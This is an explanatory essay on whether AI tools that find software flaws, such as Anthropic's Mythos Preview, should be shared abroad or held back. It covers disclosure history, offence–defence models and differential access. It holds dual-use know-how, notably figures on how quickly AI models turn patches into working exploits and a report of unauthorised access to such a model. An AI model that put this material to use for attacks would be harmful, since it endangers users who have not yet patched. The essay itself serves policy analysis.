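# Should Defensive AI Capabilities Be Shared Internationally or Held Back?

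## Defensive AI capabilities and what it means to share them

Defensive AI capabilities are AI tools, methods and knowledge intended to prevent, detect or limit harm. Some find flaws in software so that its makers can fix them. Others recognise faked video or detect early signs of an epidemic. The companies and governments that hold these capabilities have to decide whether to share them with other countries, and what would protect those countries would often also help an attacker.

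Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reports that the US AI company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. The flaw, which OpenBSD's maintainers have since fixed, let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. A model that finds flaws like this one could help every country repair the software it depends on, but it could also help an attacker exploit them before they are fixed.

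A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is a working way to use it. A *patch* is a software update that removes the vulnerability. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed, so called because the maker has had no days to prepare. Mythos Preview is a *frontier model*, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time of its release.

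### What makes a capability defensive

The word "defensive" describes how someone intends to use a capability, but it is a poor guide to what the capability can do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes how researchers took a tool designed to make molecules less toxic and, with trivial changes, used it to make them more toxic. Technology that can be used for both protection and attack is called *dual use*.

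Offensive and defensive skills overlap widely in cybersecurity. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a guide for AI developers on who should get cyber-capable models, pairs skills of each kind. It matches scouting a target with monitoring threats to one's own network, and writing malware with writing security tools. Both pairs involve much the same work for different purposes. Other pairs are closer to opposites, such as staying hidden inside a network and catching an intruder, though each takes some knowledge of the other.

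So capabilities with the same label can carry very different risks. A patch is almost purely protective, because installing it fixes a vulnerability and nobody can use it directly to attack someone else's computer. But an attacker can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong, which increases the risk to anyone who hasn't installed the patch yet.

A deepfake detector checks whether AI has generated or altered a recording or image. It protects the public and cannot forge anything itself, but a forger with a copy can run each fake through it, throw away the ones it flags and learn what gives them away.

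Attackers and defenders want the same output from a flaw-finding model. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis of the restricted release of Mythos, concludes that AI-driven flaw-finding can be used for patching almost as readily as for hacking. Whether defenders gain the advantage depends on the *offence–defence balance*, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with how much a defender must spend to stop the attack.

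### What a holder can share

"Sharing" covers several quite different acts. Roughly from the least revealing to the most, a holder can pass on:

1. A warning. In June 2026 the security agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI could outpace established cybersecurity practice within months, according to The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026). More than 100 companies, OpenAI and Microsoft among them, issued a similar warning in August, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. A warning hands over no tool.
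2. A fix, such as a patch. The recipient can install it without understanding the flaw.
3. The results of running a tool. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software, meaning software whose code anyone can read. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 of them to the maintainers of 680 projects. It follows *coordinated disclosure*: the maker hears first, and the public learns the details after a fix or a deadline. The maintainers get a list of their own weaknesses, and the model stays where it is.
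4. Supervised access to the tool. The owner keeps the model on computers it controls, checks who is using it and can cut a user off.
5. The tool itself, as a copy that the recipient runs alone. A cautious owner can hand over a weaker version, an option that *Asymmetry by Design* suggests for the most dangerous systems.
6. The method behind the tool, or the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and an *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A recipient can modify such a model, strip out its safeguards and use it offline where no one is watching. Bengio and colleagues stress that a developer cannot reverse an open-weight release.

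Some arrangements fall between sharing a list of known bugs and giving others their own account on the system. *Asymmetry by Design* describes a service in which the owner of a very capable system lets almost nobody else use it, but stages attacks with it on other organisations' networks to show them where they are weak.

The order is also less reliable at the bottom than it looks, because even a warning can teach an attacker something. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *information hazard* for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes hazards that come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from hazards that require no detail. For example, merely showing that something is possible can lead a capable rival to work on it. Drawing attention to a danger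 can do damage even when the facts are already public, because an attacker has many options and benefits from learning which ones worry defenders most. Secrecy can also give information away, since an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

One partial answer is to prove that a finding exists without describing it. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details. Nobody can feasibly work out the flaw from the hash, but once the details are public, anyone can check that they match the hash.

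### Allies, everyone or rivals

Defensive AI capabilities can be shared with allies, with rivals or with everyone. Sharing with allies limits who has access, though each additional ally is another place from which a capability could leak. Sharing with everyone helps defenders who might be overlooked in a selective arrangement, but it also gives attackers access.

States have shared technology even with rivals. Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), give several reasons why. Some risks cross borders, and no state can manage them alone. A state that leads in a technology may be safer if its rival has a protective device. Rivals may also want to make it less likely that a misunderstanding escalates, or to split a cost that neither can afford alone.

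Nationality is only one way to draw the line. *Differential access* means giving defenders earlier or fuller access to a capable AI system than other users get, and in practice it sorts people mostly by the work they do. In the sample scheme in *Asymmetry by Design*, the makers of major operating systems and security products get nearly unrestricted use of a model. Smaller security firms and independent researchers can have it write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, but cannot have it plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else gets a version with the dual-use skills blocked. The aim is a *head start*, a period in which defenders have a capability that attackers do not yet have. (*Differential technology development* applies similar thinking to research itself, speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that protection arrives first.)

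A scheme of this kind can help a foreign software company a great deal while giving its government nothing. It can also widen the gap between rich and poor defenders, because the organisations best able to guard a powerful model tend to have good security already. Water utilities, schools and hospitals are frequent targets and often cannot afford even basic protection.

### Revealing and repurposing

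Sharing can do harm by *revealing* how to attack. A bug report can show an attacker which flaw to exploit, and a detector can show forgers which of their fakes fail. This harm can occur even if the recipient only learns from what is shared and never misuses it directly. Sharing may also expose information about the party that shares. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a joint study of how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure could require that country to describe its infrastructure to a rival.

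The other danger is *repurposing*, in which someone uses the shared tool to cause harm, though not necessarily in an attack. A government could use a system that screens for faked footage as a pretext for removing genuine footage it dislikes. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI that helps a government by analysing vast streams of data could also enable surveillance and social control, and some methods of detecting outbreaks early depend on such data.

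The risk that people will repurpose a defensive tool and the risk that it will reveal a flaw call for different remedies. An owner can limit repurposing by supervising use, blocking certain requests and closing accounts, but these measures can't undo the disclosure of a flaw. Knowledge of a flaw loses most of its value once everyone has installed the patch, so fast patching is the main protection against disclosure. A tool that people can repurpose may stay dangerous for as long as it works. Releasing a model's weights creates both risks and gives up most of the remedies.

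Joint work carries a separate risk that one partner might plant a backdoor, a hidden means of access, in a system the two sides build together.

### The reasons on each side

One argument for sharing is that borders do little to contain the harm from cyberattacks. In 2017 a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, hit more than 200,000 computer systems around the world and disrupted hospitals across England, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Such a program can spread from any country that leaves flaws unfixed. Advocates of sharing add that attackers will catch up anyway. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other AI developers to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If defenders lack access until then, the result is what *Asymmetry by Design* calls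 an "offensive overhang", in which attackers have the new capability and their targets have had no chance to prepare with it. Excluding countries also creates distrust. Just Security describes European allies asking why a private US company was making decisions that so heavily affected their national security, and expects China and Russia to fear that models they cannot get will be used against them.

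Those who would hold defensive capabilities back start from the fact that nobody can undo a leak. Even a tightly controlled release can fail. Just Security reported that within weeks of the April announcement, at least one group had gained unauthorized access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Defenders are also slow to use what they receive. Of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by early November, it knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. That figure lags behind the real one because patches take time to write, but a patch also protects nobody until users install it, which commonly takes weeks or months. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026) that some volunteer maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. Whoever shares a capability also gives up an advantage. Bostrom describes the military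 version, in which an enemy copies a country's inventions and uses them against it. Anthropic argued in April that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

### Who decides

Companies have so far made many of the decisions about who gets access. Anthropic chose the first organisations to use Mythos, and OpenAI set its own terms for a rival cyber model. By June the EU had offers of access from both, but most of the world's governments and central banks had none, according to Chatham House.

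Governments have intervened in these decisions. Just Security cites reports that the US administration resisted Anthropic's plan to admit another 70 organisations. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by July, Washington was deciding which NATO allies could use the most cyber-capable models.

Standards bodies set common procedures, such as how to secure a model's weights or report an incident, and seldom distribute tools. Bucknall and colleagues consider this one of the easier areas for rivals to cooperate in, because standards mostly record what all sides already know. They also note that states and companies use standard-setting to advance their own interests.

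No international body allocates access to frontier models. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent organisation, with members from industry and government, might eventually take over large-scale security work. In October, Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, who apply to the company.

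## The proposal to develop and spread protective technology first

Advocates of differential technology development doubt that anyone can stop a dangerous technology for good. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and dangerous technologies share so much of their science that nobody could suppress only the dangerous ones. He also thought that keeping military research secret worked for perhaps half a decade. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes him on both points. But a delay is still useful if it lasts until protective technology is ready.

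People pursued this aim long before it had a name. Sandberg suggests in *Differential Technology Development* that the followers of Mo Zi, in China's Warring States period, may have been the first. They taught cities under attack how to defend themselves, hoping to make conquest impractical.

### From Bostrom to d/acc

Nick Bostrom proposed the modern version of this policy in *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper on dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He also urged states there to stop seeking safety through their own strength and to build an international security system that could prevent arms races. He applied the policy to AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

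Bostrom also proposed the technology completion conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important capability that some possible technology could give them. If so, a ban only postpones a technology, but people can still influence which technologies arrive first. Sandberg gives the example of vaccination, which could have come before long sea voyages and would then have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas. The philosopher Toby Ord endorsed the policy in *The Precipice* (2020) on practical grounds, because speeding up protection may be possible even where stopping the danger is not.

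In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into something a research funder could apply. They sort protective technologies by how each reduces risk. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does for a fossil-fuel power plant. Defensive technologies protect people from the risky technology without changing it. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less danger. Their main precedent is clean energy. Sandberg notes that the price of a solar module has dropped by about 20% with every doubling of the total shipped.

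The policy requires someone who can foresee a technology's effects and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, even late in the spread of a harmful technology. They present the approach as one of several ways to think about governing innovation. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), keeps the approach under a new name.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, added a concern about power. His essay *My techno-optimism* (November 2023) proposed "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. In a passage quoted by Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, he criticised plans to save the world by "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". In November 2024 he gave a talk, *The d/acc Vision*, at a summit whose topics included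 biological defence, computer security and ways for the public to work out what is true. A second essay, *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), added an emergency measure for AI that would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two to give people time to prepare.

All these proposals concern what to build and when, not who should receive it. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post on safety technologies, treats distribution as a separate problem from invention. A government that follows the policy by funding a flaw-finding tool before criminals have one must still decide whether to keep the tool, lend it to allies or publish it. Buterin's distrust of small groups favours sharing it widely, but the risk of arming attackers can favour restricting it. Two theoretical analyses help show when each consideration should outweigh the other.

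### What happens when both sides invest more

Giving a flaw-finding tool to the whole world strengthens both attackers and defenders. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask which side gains more when this happens. Earlier writers often treated the offence–defence balance as a fixed ratio. Under that assumption, an attacker who needed $3 million to overcome a $1 million defence would need $6 million to overcome a $2 million one. Garfinkel and Dafoe let the ratio change with the amount spent.

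Their model of zero-days is simple enough to work by hand. A piece of software has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, both at random, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. The defender has missed any given flaw with probability (N − D)/N, so the attacker can expect to end up with this many zero-days:

A × (N − D)/N

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and both sides always find the same number. If each finds 10, the attacker has 9 usable flaws, because the defender has missed most of what the attacker found. The attacker's total peaks at 25 when each side finds 50, then falls to 9 when each finds 90 and to zero when each finds all 100. More effort by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

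The attacker's workload follows the same pattern. To expect one zero-day, the attacker must find 2 of the 100 flaws if the defender has fixed 50, 10 if the defender has fixed 90, and all 100 if the defender has fixed 99.

An attacker needs only one gap, but the number of gaps is limited, so a defender with enough resources could close them. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in land war. France's Maginot Line covered only part of the border, partly because of cost, and Germany exploited this in 1940. They suggest that if both sides had had twice the resources, the defence would plausibly have done better.

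Some defences may never close every gap. A warship, for example, might shoot down incoming missiles with interceptors that each stop their target nine times in ten. On average, one missile would get through if 10 faced 10 interceptors, and ten would get through if 100 faced 100. Enough interceptors could in principle block every missile, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that so many could fly without getting in each other's way.

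The model partly supports sharing flaw-finding AI with defenders first. Raising D alone always leaves the attacker with fewer zero-days. The problem at low levels of effort arises when A rises too, as it would after a leak or an open release. Garfinkel and Dafoe also find that defenders do better when both sides tend to discover the same flaws, and they think highly optimised tools might have this effect. If so, a copy of the AI would be less useful to a thief once defenders had run the same AI and fixed the flaws it found.

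However, the model assumes that finding a flaw removes it and that nobody writes new flawed code. The first assumption is far from current practice, since Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported. D in the formula is therefore far smaller than the number of flaws found. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) adds that the theory assumes defenders invest when the threat grows. Many companies, however, run old software, employ few security staff and spend more only after an attack has succeeded.

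Defence depends on speed as well as effort. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who must get past a series of defences before anyone detects them. Small changes in the ratio of detection speed to break-in speed correspond to exponential changes in the number of attacks the defences can withstand. Defenders can improve this ratio by slowing intruders down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions.

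### Whether publishing helps attackers or defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing a particular piece of research will prevent more harm than it enables. They wrote after OpenAI delayed releasing its text-generating model GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from computer security, where coordinated disclosure is routine. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments applied to AI.

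Publication does little harm if attackers already know what is published or would soon learn it without help. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but unable to discover it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what the holder releases. A scientific insight helps experts who had nearly reached it on their own, while a model's weights help people who could not afford to train the model themselves. A tool that works at the press of a button helps even beginners.

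Researchers often defend a risky publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because every group could use it. They ask researchers to choose the rule they would want the whole field to follow. The same reasoning applies to countries and companies that each defend a release by pointing to the others.

Publication helps defenders only if someone can turn the knowledge into protection. With software, programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it over the internet. The master-key systems in offices and hotels are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. He said himself that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of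 abandoning master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that publication was probably less helpful to security in AI than in software, because AI misuse often exploits social habits. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which a software patch cannot fix.

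Flaw-finding AI partly fits both sides of this comparison. It produces knowledge of software flaws, the kind of knowledge that favours defenders most, but it also gives less skilled attackers an ability they lacked. Slow patching reduces the benefit to defenders. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Sharing the flaws the tool finds therefore passes Shevlane and Dafoe's test more easily than sharing the tool itself, and passes most easily when the recipients patch quickly.

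### A worked example of leaks and benefits

Each recipient of a tool is someone it can protect and also someone who might leak it. A small model, with invented numbers, shows how these effects combine as the circle of recipients grows. Suppose each defender with the tool prevents harm worth b = 5. Each also leaks it to attackers with probability q = 1%, independently of the others. The first leak costs L = 1,000, and later leaks cost nothing more because attackers already have the tool. The chance that none of n defenders leaks it is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the net value of sharing is:

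V(n) = bn − L[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

| Defenders with the tool | Chance of a leak | Net value if a leak costs 1,000 | Net value if a leak costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −5 | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | −46 | +2 |
| 69 | 50% | −155 | +95 |
| 100 | 63% | −134 | +183 |
| 160 | 80% | about 0 | +400 |
| 200 | 87% | +134 | +567 |

With L = 1,000, sharing with one defender gains 5 but carries a 1% chance of losing 1,000, an expected loss of 10. Each further defender also adds a gain of 5 but slightly less risk than the one before, since a new leak matters only if nobody has leaked already. From the seventieth defender on, the added expected loss is less than 5, so the net total starts to rise, and it becomes positive at 160 defenders.

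In this version of the model, the worst choice is to share with 69 defenders, because the holder then faces a 50% chance of a leak and has protected too few people to make up for it. The holder should share with nobody if fewer than 160 suitable defenders exist, and with all of them if more exist.

Now suppose attackers are close to building the tool themselves, so the harm from a leak is only 500. The first defender's benefit equals the average harm from trusting it, and each later defender adds more benefit than harm on average, so sharing never does more harm than good on average. In general, this holds whenever b, the benefit from one defender, is at least q × L, the average harm from trusting that defender.

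Sandberg describes similar arithmetic as the "unilateralist's curse". When many well-meaning actors can each release something harmful, the chance that at least one of them misjudges it approaches certainty as their number grows. He adds that protective projects benefit from the same logic, because they can go ahead if just one funder recognises their value.

Real defenders differ in importance, which changes the result. Suppose ten of them, perhaps the makers of the main operating systems and browsers, are worth 50 each because their fixes reach everybody, and the rest are still worth 5. Sharing with only those ten is worth about 404. Expanding the group to 69 lowers the total to about 295, and the group must reach 144 before the total exceeds 404 again. If the others seldom install updates and are worth only 1 each, the group must pass 900. Sharing with a small, well-chosen group can then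 be sensible, which is the reasoning behind differential access.

Leaks are also correlated. If every recipient relies on the same contractor, a single breach there exposes the tool however many recipients there are. In the extreme case, the whole group shares one 1% chance of a leak, so the average loss stays at 10 and sharing has a net benefit from the third defender onwards. A wider circle may also bring in careless members. With a 5% leak rate for everyone, the low point falls to −676, at 45 defenders, but the break-even point rises only to 200 defenders because the total loss can never exceed 1,000.

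That cap is reassuring only when L is modest. If the loss from a leak were a million, the holder would need about 200,000 defenders to break even, and most tools have fewer defenders than that. The model also omits that excluding defenders does more harm after a leak, because they then face attackers who have the tool.

### Objections to putting protection first

One objection is that nobody can reliably tell protective technology from dangerous technology in advance. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, welcomed Buterin's essay for bringing together ideas often thought to be in tension. But any programme based on the essay has to tell the two kinds of technology apart early, when there is the least evidence. As an example of failure, Sandberg cites Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet researcher who in the 1960s studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors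 saw no reason to stop him from publishing, and American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber.

Sandberg replies that foresight is unreliable but often good enough. It works best when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, as the power of nuclear weapons did, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. People who disagree about where a technology will lead may still agree on what would make it safer. But he considers general-purpose technologies poor candidates for foresight, and frontier models are among the most general technologies. Holders can partly avoid this problem by judging a patch separately from the model that produced it.

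The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that building AI defences may also advance attackers' capabilities and shift the balance between attack and defence in unpredictable ways. Anyone weighing such a project has to consider the new harms it might enable as well as its immediate value.

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn thinks it is probably not very useful to ask which side the balance favours, because the goal either way is to find technology and policies that push it further towards defence. This partly answers the concern that defensive research could help attackers. On this view, that possibility is a reason to choose projects carefully rather than abandon them all.

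The objection is harder to answer in biology. Moulange's *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* cites a study by the research organisation RAND that identified five asymmetries between attack and defence, four of which favour the attacker. For example, a pathogen copies itself, while people have to manufacture and deliver a vaccine.

A partial shift towards defence may not help even where it is possible. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because they must then arm heavily to deter attacks and any war is large. A protective technology that reduced a large offensive advantage to a moderate one could therefore leave both states worse off. The model describes war between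 states, so it applies less to criminals, who don't have to weigh a counterattack in the same way.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

The worked example treats the harm from a leak as fixed, but that harm can fall as defenders prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that governments should prepare for new AI capabilities to spread, because preventing the spread indefinitely would require ever more intrusive control over computing. A new capability first appears in the models of a few leading developers, since nobody else can afford to build them, and spreads as the cost of matching it falls. Toner calls the time before it spreads an "adaptation buffer" and says governments should use it to strengthen defences.

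Anthropic estimates that the buffer for Mythos-class models is roughly 6 to 12 months. A careful organisation could install many rounds of updates in that time, but one that takes months over each update would waste most of it. Toner's argument also bears on whether to share narrowly or widely. A holder could start with the few defenders whose fixes reach everyone, while a leak would do the most damage, and share more widely as attackers catch up.

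The value of the extra time depends on what people can do with it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a regulator who decides how fast a technology may grow. Slower growth gives the regulator time to learn whether the technology is harmful and gives others time to develop remedies. Early preparation is especially valuable if harms become harder to reduce as the technology grows.

Delaying AI development can increase the risk of catastrophe if safety research makes too little progress in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models how to pace AI development, including a rule that slows development to keep risk below a ceiling. When safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the model's baseline, this rule raises the risk of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points, because development slows so much that a lower level of danger lasts long enough to cause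 more harm overall. The size and even the direction of such effects depend on how the model represents danger.

In some fields, extra time and better tools may not be enough. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of AI models that predict how proteins behave. Even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a poison designed with a somewhat weaker one.

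## Disclosure of software flaws

For decades, people who find software flaws have had to decide whether to share protective knowledge that also helps attackers. In the early 1990s, a researcher who found a flaw would typically tell the software's maker in private and wait, with no deadline for a fix. Some makers took so long that researchers set up public mailing lists, such as Bugtraq, and posted flaws there. Supporters of this practice, called *full disclosure*, argued that makers hurry only when their customers know about a flaw.

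Many software makers preferred to keep flaws secret. In 2001, after several worms had exploited published flaws, Scott Culp of Microsoft accused researchers of "information anarchy" for publishing instructions that attackers could copy. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, asked whether looking for flaws was worthwhile at all. Reporting a flaw that nobody else would have found may do net harm, because the patch reveals it to attackers and many users won't install the patch in time.

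### The 90-day deadline

Coordinated disclosure became the compromise once researchers added a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that passes researchers' reports to software makers, announced in 2000 that it would normally publish a flaw after 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, set a 90-day deadline when it started in 2014. The team warns each maker in its first report that the details will become public at the deadline if no fix is available by then (Google Project Zero, 2019).

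The team soon enforced this against large companies, publishing flaws in Apple and Microsoft products after both missed the deadline. The bitter dispute that followed led Project Zero to soften its terms. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reports that makers could get 14 extra days if they had already scheduled a patch. By 2020 makers were fixing 97.7% of the reported flaws within the deadline, according to TechRadar's *Google Project Zero changes rules on revealing cyberattacks*. Nobody knows how many they would have fixed without a deadline, but Project Zero credited the policy with making fixes much faster.

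In 2021 Project Zero began waiting another 30 days before publishing the details of a flaw that the maker had fixed on time, so that users could install the patch (Paganini, 2021, *Google Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure policy moving to a "90+30" model*). If attackers are already using a flaw, Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the maker seven days to fix it instead of 90.

The newest practice is to warn the public about a flaw without giving its technical details. Willis (2025), who leads Project Zero, announced a trial in which the team publishes the maker's name, the affected product and the date the deadline expires within about a week of reporting each flaw. Companies that build the product into their own products can then prepare for the fix. Google applies the same terms to Big Sleep, its AI system for finding flaws.

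Software makers in every country get the same deadline, and users everywhere get the patch. Only knowledge of the flaw stays within a small group, for a few months at most.

### What happens after a patch

Once a patch is released, attackers can use it to find the flaw and try to exploit it before users update. Security specialists call a flaw at this stage an *N-day* because some number of days has passed since the fix came out.

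Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, measured attacks before and after software flaws became public. They had records of the programs downloaded on 11 million Windows computers whose owners used Symantec security software and had agreed to share data. They listed the malicious files known to exploit flaws that were already public, then searched the records for those files. A file that appeared before the flaw it exploited became public was evidence of a zero-day attack.

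They found 18 such flaws from 2008 to 2011, and nobody had previously reported zero-day attacks on 11 of them. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before the flaw became public, and the longest lasted 30 months. Fifteen of the 18 flaws were used against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

That increase overstates the harm from disclosure, so it is a weaker argument for secrecy than it sounds. The earlier figures count downloads of malicious files, while the later ones count files that antivirus software had recognised. Up-to-date software could therefore stop many of the later attacks, whereas victims of the earlier attacks had almost no defence. The method also missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's own analysts had recorded, partly because it could not trace exploits hidden in documents. The study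 does show that disclosure shifts the risk from a few chosen targets, who can't detect the attacks, to everyone who is slow to install the updates that would block them.

Attackers also anticipate disclosure. In 2011, intruders who broke into the security company RSA sent the same exploit file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public, apparently to use it as much as they could.

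### How AI has changed the race

Turning a patch into an exploit used to take scarce experts weeks. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. When the researchers tested Anthropic's models on recent patches, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 security fixes for the Firefox browser, the first in just under an hour. Firefox's developers publish code changes before they ship the finished update, and the update fixing that first flaw was still 18 days away.

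Windows patches are harder to turn into exploits because Microsoft does not publish its source code. Mythos Preview still turned eight of 21 into exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. On a typical schedule for Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations, 90% of computers receive a patch after seven days, and forced restarts come on day 11. The Firefox tests used only the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. A real attacker must also find targets and avoid detection, but turning a patch into an exploit, the slowest and most expensive step, now takes hours.

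Attackers do not seem to have made full use of this yet. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 flaws that the security company VulnCheck learned attackers were using in the first half of 2026. The median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. However, the number exploited within 31 days was about 200, much as in the two previous years, although the number of published flaws had risen sharply. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. Evidence of exploitation often emerges months later, so these totals will grow.

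Defenders now have far more patches to install. CyberScoop (2026) reported that Microsoft's monthly update in July 2026 fixed 622 flaws, about three times the previous record of 206, set in June. The US cybersecurity agency now tells federal departments to patch the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days.

Models that can work out a flaw from its patch weaken one part of the compromise. Project Zero withholds the details of a flaw for an extra 30 days, which protects users only if attackers need those details. Fast automatic updates therefore become more valuable. Countries with many old machines, or with hospitals and factories that can't easily restart their systems, are most at risk.

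### How often others find the same flaw

Rescorla's doubt about reporting flaws can be tested by asking how often two people find the same one independently. Researchers call this *rediscovery*. Suppose that keeping a flaw secret for a year is worth V to an intelligence agency, and that a hostile party who finds it will do harm H. If p is the chance of that happening within the year, secrecy pays only when:

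V > p × H

If the harm from rediscovery would be ten times the value of keeping a flaw secret, the agency should keep flaws with less than a 10% chance of rediscovery and report the rest. The estimated chance is below 10% in one of the two main studies and above 10% in the other.

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, obtained data covering 2002 to 2016 on more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group that develops them. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years after its discovery before the flaw became public or otherwise stopped being a zero-day. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.8% of the flaws in the group's stock in a typical year, and fewer than 1% in a typical 90 days.

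Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked instead at flaws that people had reported to software makers. They collected more than 2,600 records of mostly serious flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws had come from two or more independent finders. Of the three large products, Chrome had the lowest rate, at 10.8%, and Android the highest, at 21.9%.

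The gap matters more the longer a holder keeps the secret. If the chance of rediscovery were the same every year, it would build up like this:

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8% (Ablon and Bogart) | 6% | 16% | 26% |
| 10.8% (Herr and colleagues, Chrome) | 11% | 29% | 44% |
| 21.9% (Herr and colleagues, Android) | 22% | 52% | 71% |

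The chance that someone else will find the same flaw probably falls with time, since easy flaws are found first. Herr and colleagues found that in both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. But few people report a flaw after it has been patched, so their data would include few later rediscoveries.

The two studies also measured different things. A private exploit developer's collection probably resembles an agency's stock more closely than a browser's public bug list does, because an agency wants flaws that are useful for spying and that others will miss. But the private collection is small and secret, and only 127 of its exploits had usable dates. Neither study establishes how often a hostile government finds the flaws another government is hiding. The July 2017 version of *Taking Stock* suggested that flaws the US government kept secret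 and others rediscovered might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. The October revision dropped the calculation because nobody outside government knows what the agencies hold.

Even if different parties rarely find the same flaw, that does not settle whether flaws should be disclosed. Ablon and Bogart point out that a low overlap rate could mean software contains so many flaws that fixing one barely helps, since an attacker will use another, or that serious flaws are very hard to find. Either reading favours keeping a stock of undisclosed flaws. But someone who thinks the worst outcomes are severe enough can accept the same numbers and still want every flaw fixed.

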